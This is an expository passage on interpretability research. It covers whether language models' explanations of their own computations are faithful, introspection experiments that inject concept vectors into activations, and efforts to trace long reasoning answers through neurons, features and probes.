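Asking a model why it wrote something would be much easier than tracing its computation, but its explanation can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with the sum 36 + 59, for which Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size separately. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph for "95" in that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum, so Claude had not switched to the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do them.

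Such explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer is a better guide to its other answers than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer. But an explanation can predict behaviour without describing the process behind it. For example, "I carried the 1" correctly predicts that Claude will get similar sums right, even if Claude didn't add the numbers that way.

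In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested more directly whether models can report their internal states. Lindsey subtracted a model's activations on ordinary text from its activations on text in capital letters, then added the difference to the residual stream while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said at once that it noticed something to do with loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent the other details they give.

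Another of its experiments is more directly about what causes a word. Lindsey inserted "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense and asked the model about it, and the model said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected a vector for "bread" into the model's activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's account therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text, but the account was wrong about where the word came from.

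Later studies disagree about how much models can detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reproduced the effect in open models, again without false alarms, and found that noticing an injection and naming it depend on largely different mechanisms. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models can tell that something unusual has happened but often make up what it was. The study compares this to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's well-known 1977 account of how people explain themselves. *Latent Introspection* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's responses carried some information about which concept had been injected, even after the injection had ended. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also concludes that models process information about their internal states before reporting on them.

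Other papers are more sceptical. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than another model's. Sampling temperature sets how random a model's output is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models explain their own activations better than other models do, but attributes this to their architecture, since a model already works in its own internal format and another model has to translate it.

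Even the favourable results come from tests with a strong signal that researchers added on purpose. An ordinary word depends on many smaller contributions, and none of these tests shows that a model can pick them out. A model's explanation is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by intervening on the features or sentences it mentions.

### Neurons and features in long answers by late 2026

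An answer of 4,208 tokens, the average in *Thought Anchors*, would involve about 1.9 billion neuron activations in Llama 3.1 8B. An attribution graph covers one token, and an experienced user needs an hour or two to understand it, so going through the whole answer would take two to four years of full-time work. Most of the graphs might also give no satisfying explanation, as happened with single prompts.

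Researchers have therefore studied particular parts of the process. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examined models that count items in a long text by listing them first. Just before the model writes each item, certain attention heads attend mainly to the next record in the text. A simple classifier could read the running count from the activations at the listed items with 98% accuracy. When the model answered without listing the items, accuracy was 46% using the activations at the original items. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found that features that a model uses in both its reasoning and its answer have most of the causal effect, while features specific to the answer add little.

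*Prune to Probe* (2026) comes closest to identifying neurons. It searched the last eight layers for neurons that keep a model reasoning after it has reached the right answer. Ablating them lowers the margin between continuing and stopping, and the study compared them with random neurons from the same layers. It cautions that the same neurons may do other things at other positions or in other tasks. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect when a model has settled on its answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe responded within two sentences of the right point in 92% of maths solutions. Like other probes, it doesn't show which neurons led the model to that answer.

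None of these studies traces a long answer from beginning to end. Bogdan and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and say it doesn't yet deal properly with overdetermination.

Combining the two kinds of method might make the task manageable. Bigelow and colleagues suggested patching activations at forking tokens in 2024. For the question about the actress, resampling has already identified the 34th token as the one that matters, so a single attribution graph for "Mia" over "Robin" at that token might explain most of what went wrong.
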